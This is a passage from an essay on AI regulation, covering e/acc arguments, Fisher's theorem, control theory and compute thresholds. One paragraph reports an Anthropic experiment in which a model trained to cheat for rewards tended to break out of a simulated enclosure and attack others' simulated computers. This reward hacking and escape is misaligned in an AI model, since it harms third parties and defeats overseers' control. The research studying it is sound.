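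AI is harder to restrain than cloning because it already earns a lot of money, and harder to restrain than warheads because thousands of companies want to use it. Even if AI is inevitable, that is no argument against delaying it. A believer in inevitability could object that a 50-year delay isn't prevention, which may be true, but such a delay could still cover most of the working life of everyone now writing AI policy.

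A better argument that AI development is inevitable relies only on probability. Suppose five countries or companies could each build a forbidden system, and each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that all of them keep to it for 30 years is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If inspections reduced the yearly chance of a violation to 0.2 per cent for each party, the chance that all of them comply would rise to about 74 per cent. People can therefore make a ban more likely to last by reducing the number of parties able to break it and by making violations easier to detect.

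Land also believes that nobody can stop AI, because he thinks it is inherent in capitalism. A writer in CounterPunch answers that AI is a political project built with public subsidies, which the writer estimates at hundreds of billions of dollars. Judging by the article's figures, cutting government contracts alone wouldn't achieve much. The article puts US federal commitments to AI at $7.2 billion, which is 0.3 per cent of the $2.52 trillion it gives for projected worldwide AI spending in 2026. Governments have more influence through building permits, electricity connections and the supply of chips.

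### Fisher's theorem and the case for variety

Verdon's notes cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection as the reason over-regulation slows progress. The actual theorem is narrower than the version in the notes. It states that the part of the change in average fitness caused by natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variance that comes from the separate effects of individual genes.

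Bacteria that reproduce by dividing are the simplest case. Suppose strain A grows at rate a and strain B at rate b, and A makes up a share p of the population. The average growth rate is m = pa + (1 − p)b. A's share rises at the rate p(a − m), which equals p(1 − p)(a − b). Each unit of A's share that replaces B adds a − b to the average, so

dm/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)²,

and the right side is exactly the variance in growth rate. If A grows at 1.0 per hour and B at 0.6, the average rises by 0.04 per hour each hour when the strains are equally common.

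The word "additive" matters in organisms with two copies of each gene. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene tend to survive better than people with none or two. Those with none have less protection from malaria, and those with two have a severe disease. Once the gene reaches its balancing frequency, people still differ a great deal in fitness, but none of that variance is additive, so selection no longer raises average fitness.

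Firms fit the theorem less well than any of these organisms do. A method that works in one company may fail in another with different staff and customers, just as a gene's effect can depend on a partner gene. But a firm can copy a rival's success in months, without waiting for firms like itself to die out, so an industry may improve faster than the theorem predicts. The frontier of AI also has very few companies, and in a population of five, luck can easily outweigh a small difference in quality.

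Even if the theorem did apply to firms, it wouldn't show that every rule greatly slows adaptation. Suppose differences in product design contribute 0.04 to the variance in growth, and differences in safety practice contribute 0.01. A law that made everyone follow the same safety practice would slow adaptation by a fifth at most. Some of that lost growth might have gone to companies that grew by risking other people's safety. A rule that allowed only one kind of neural network would probably slow adaptation much more.

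David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, makes a stronger argument that regulation would reduce variety. He says the rules Amodei wants would impose fixed costs that large companies can afford but the makers of many small, specialised models can't. Fixed costs do tend to drive small firms out of a market. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies. That answers much of Sacks's objection, but it leaves open what to do about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

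### What planners can't know

The best argument for variety comes from Hayek rather than Fisher. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and a planner who chooses one method for everyone loses the information that the other methods would have produced. Suppose ten teams each try a different approach with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent, but only 10 per cent if a regulator makes all ten use the same approach.

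The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If each experiment has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, ten of them have a 9.6 per cent chance of causing at least one. Learning by experiment therefore works well when a failure mainly harms the people who chose to run the experiment. A new app that nobody likes mainly harms the company that released it, but an agent that attacks another company's computers harms people who had no say in the experiment.

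Rules about containment can preserve much of the benefit of experimentation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it with another AI system simulating the results of its actions. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated computers belonging to others. Versions without this training misbehaved less. No planner could have been sure of that result beforehand, and the researchers obtained it without letting the model act on the real internet.

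Slowing down can also leave more time for this kind of experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him today. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because researchers have something to study. An argument from discovery can therefore favour a slower pace if the missing knowledge is about safety and takes longer to gain than new capabilities.

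### Steering a system nobody fully understands

Verdon also argues in his notes that governments steer society badly because officials use crude models of it and see only part of what is happening. He adds that information loses detail as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everything below. He concludes that controlling society precisely is practically impossible because it is chaotic.

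W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, stated part of this argument precisely in the 1950s. Suppose 1,000 kinds of disturbance can occur, and each leads to a different outcome under any given response. A regulator with 10 possible responses can reduce the number of outcomes to 100 at best. So a few simple rules can't hold a complicated society in one chosen state.

But most regulation doesn't attempt that. A speed limit, for example, doesn't determine where anyone drives. If a regulator only has to avoid a handful of disasters, the 100 remaining outcomes may all be acceptable. Verdon's objection is strong against central planning of the whole economy but much weaker against a few limits on what AI developers may do.

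Control is also possible in chaotic systems. Tiny changes in these systems grow quickly, which ruins long-range forecasts but also means that a tiny push can have a large effect. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to keep a chaotic system in a regular cycle with small, well-timed adjustments. Other researchers soon did this with a vibrating metal ribbon. The method needs frequent measurements and quick corrections, but no long-range forecast.

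A nuclear reactor is a closer comparison for AI that helps build its successor. In a typical reactor, a neutron released by one fission causes the next after about a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation of neutrons were 0.1 per cent larger than the last, the power would rise about 22,000-fold in a second, too fast for anyone to control. But a little under 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge several seconds late, which raises the average time between generations to about a tenth of a second. The same growth per generation then increases the power by only about 1 per cent a second, which operators can manage by moving control rods that absorb neutrons.

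For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that raises the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making the next one more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the delay to a control rod, though it works more like delayed neutrons, which slow a reactor's chain reaction enough to control it. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

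Suppose building each model takes 120 days now, and AI eventually reduces this to 10. Without a wait, new generations would come 12 times as often. With a 75-day wait, the full cycle would shrink from 195 days to 85, so they would come only 2.3 times as often. With a 14-day wait, they would come 5.6 times as often. A wait therefore slows development relatively little when models take a long time to build, but much more when they are built quickly. This calculation assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait, but people and older models would in fact continue it.

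The lack of good measurements is a more serious obstacle to controlling AI than chaos is. AI regulators don't yet have instruments as reliable as those reactor operators use. Amodei's main remedy is to place outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully done this, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

Buterin's selective acceleration needs even less central control. Governments have steered other technologies without predicting the details. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which helped create a market large enough for manufacturers to cut their costs. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2020. A government could pay for air filters or secure software in the same way, although it would have to judge which technologies are defensive.

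### Why laws count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

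Legislators can use these numbers because large computations require a lot of equipment. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 64,000 H100 chips if it uses 20 per cent of their rated capacity, the share Fu gave for leading training runs. Those chips would have cost nearly $2 billion at 2023 prices and draw about 45 megawatts before cooling. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period needs a tenth as many chips. Very few factories can make such chips, so governments can track sales, and a building that gives off 45 megawatts of heat is hard to hide. Developers could spread a run over several sites, but they would still have to buy the chips.

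In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested using the same bottleneck to slow AI development in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would keep working only if they received signed permission every week from several international bodies. By withholding permission, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. The proposal works only if manufacturers build the lock into the chips beforehand and nobody finds a way round it.

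This physical basis for regulation exists only because today's chips are far from the Landauer limit. A machine that did the same run at that limit, erasing only 32 bits per operation, would draw about 1.2 watts and be easy to hide. Even at the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for today's kind of transistor, the run would draw only about 220 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Inspectors would then have to count chips instead of looking for power and heat.

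The usual objection to compute thresholds is that FLOP doesn't measure capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run just under California's threshold two years from now will achieve what would take about nine times as much compute today. A developer can also improve a small model by training it on the output of a large one, or improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, without adding much to the training compute. Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with better algorithms, but it would cover more and more small developers.

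Supporters can reply that the threshold is meant to select models for closer scrutiny, not to measure how dangerous they are. A developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, but it can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so the largest training runs are still a sensible place to look for new dangers. The European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if other evidence shows that it is just as capable, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is safe.

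That reply works for the most advanced models but not for older abilities that later take less computation to reproduce. If a model could help someone attack a power grid in 2026, a much smaller training run might produce the same ability a few years later, below any threshold that only large companies reach. Amodei's November proposal would let an agency block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but doesn't propose specific levels. An agency could use the amount of computation to decide which developers to inspect and capability tests to decide which models they may release, but test results are much easier to dispute than a count of operations.

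### Has thermodynamics influenced officials?

There is little evidence that e/acc's physics has persuaded people in government. Ya Libnan reports that Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and complains about its cost to small developers. Neither objection involves entropy or the "will of the universe". But Sacks is one official commenting on one plan, and others in government may find the physics persuasive.

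Verdon's satisfaction with the Trump administration's policy doesn't show that the thermodynamic argument influenced that policy either. An official who opposes regulation to help the economy or stay ahead of China would probably hold the same view without having heard of dissipative adaptation. Better evidence would be a speech or memo in which an official used the thermodynamic argument to justify a decision.
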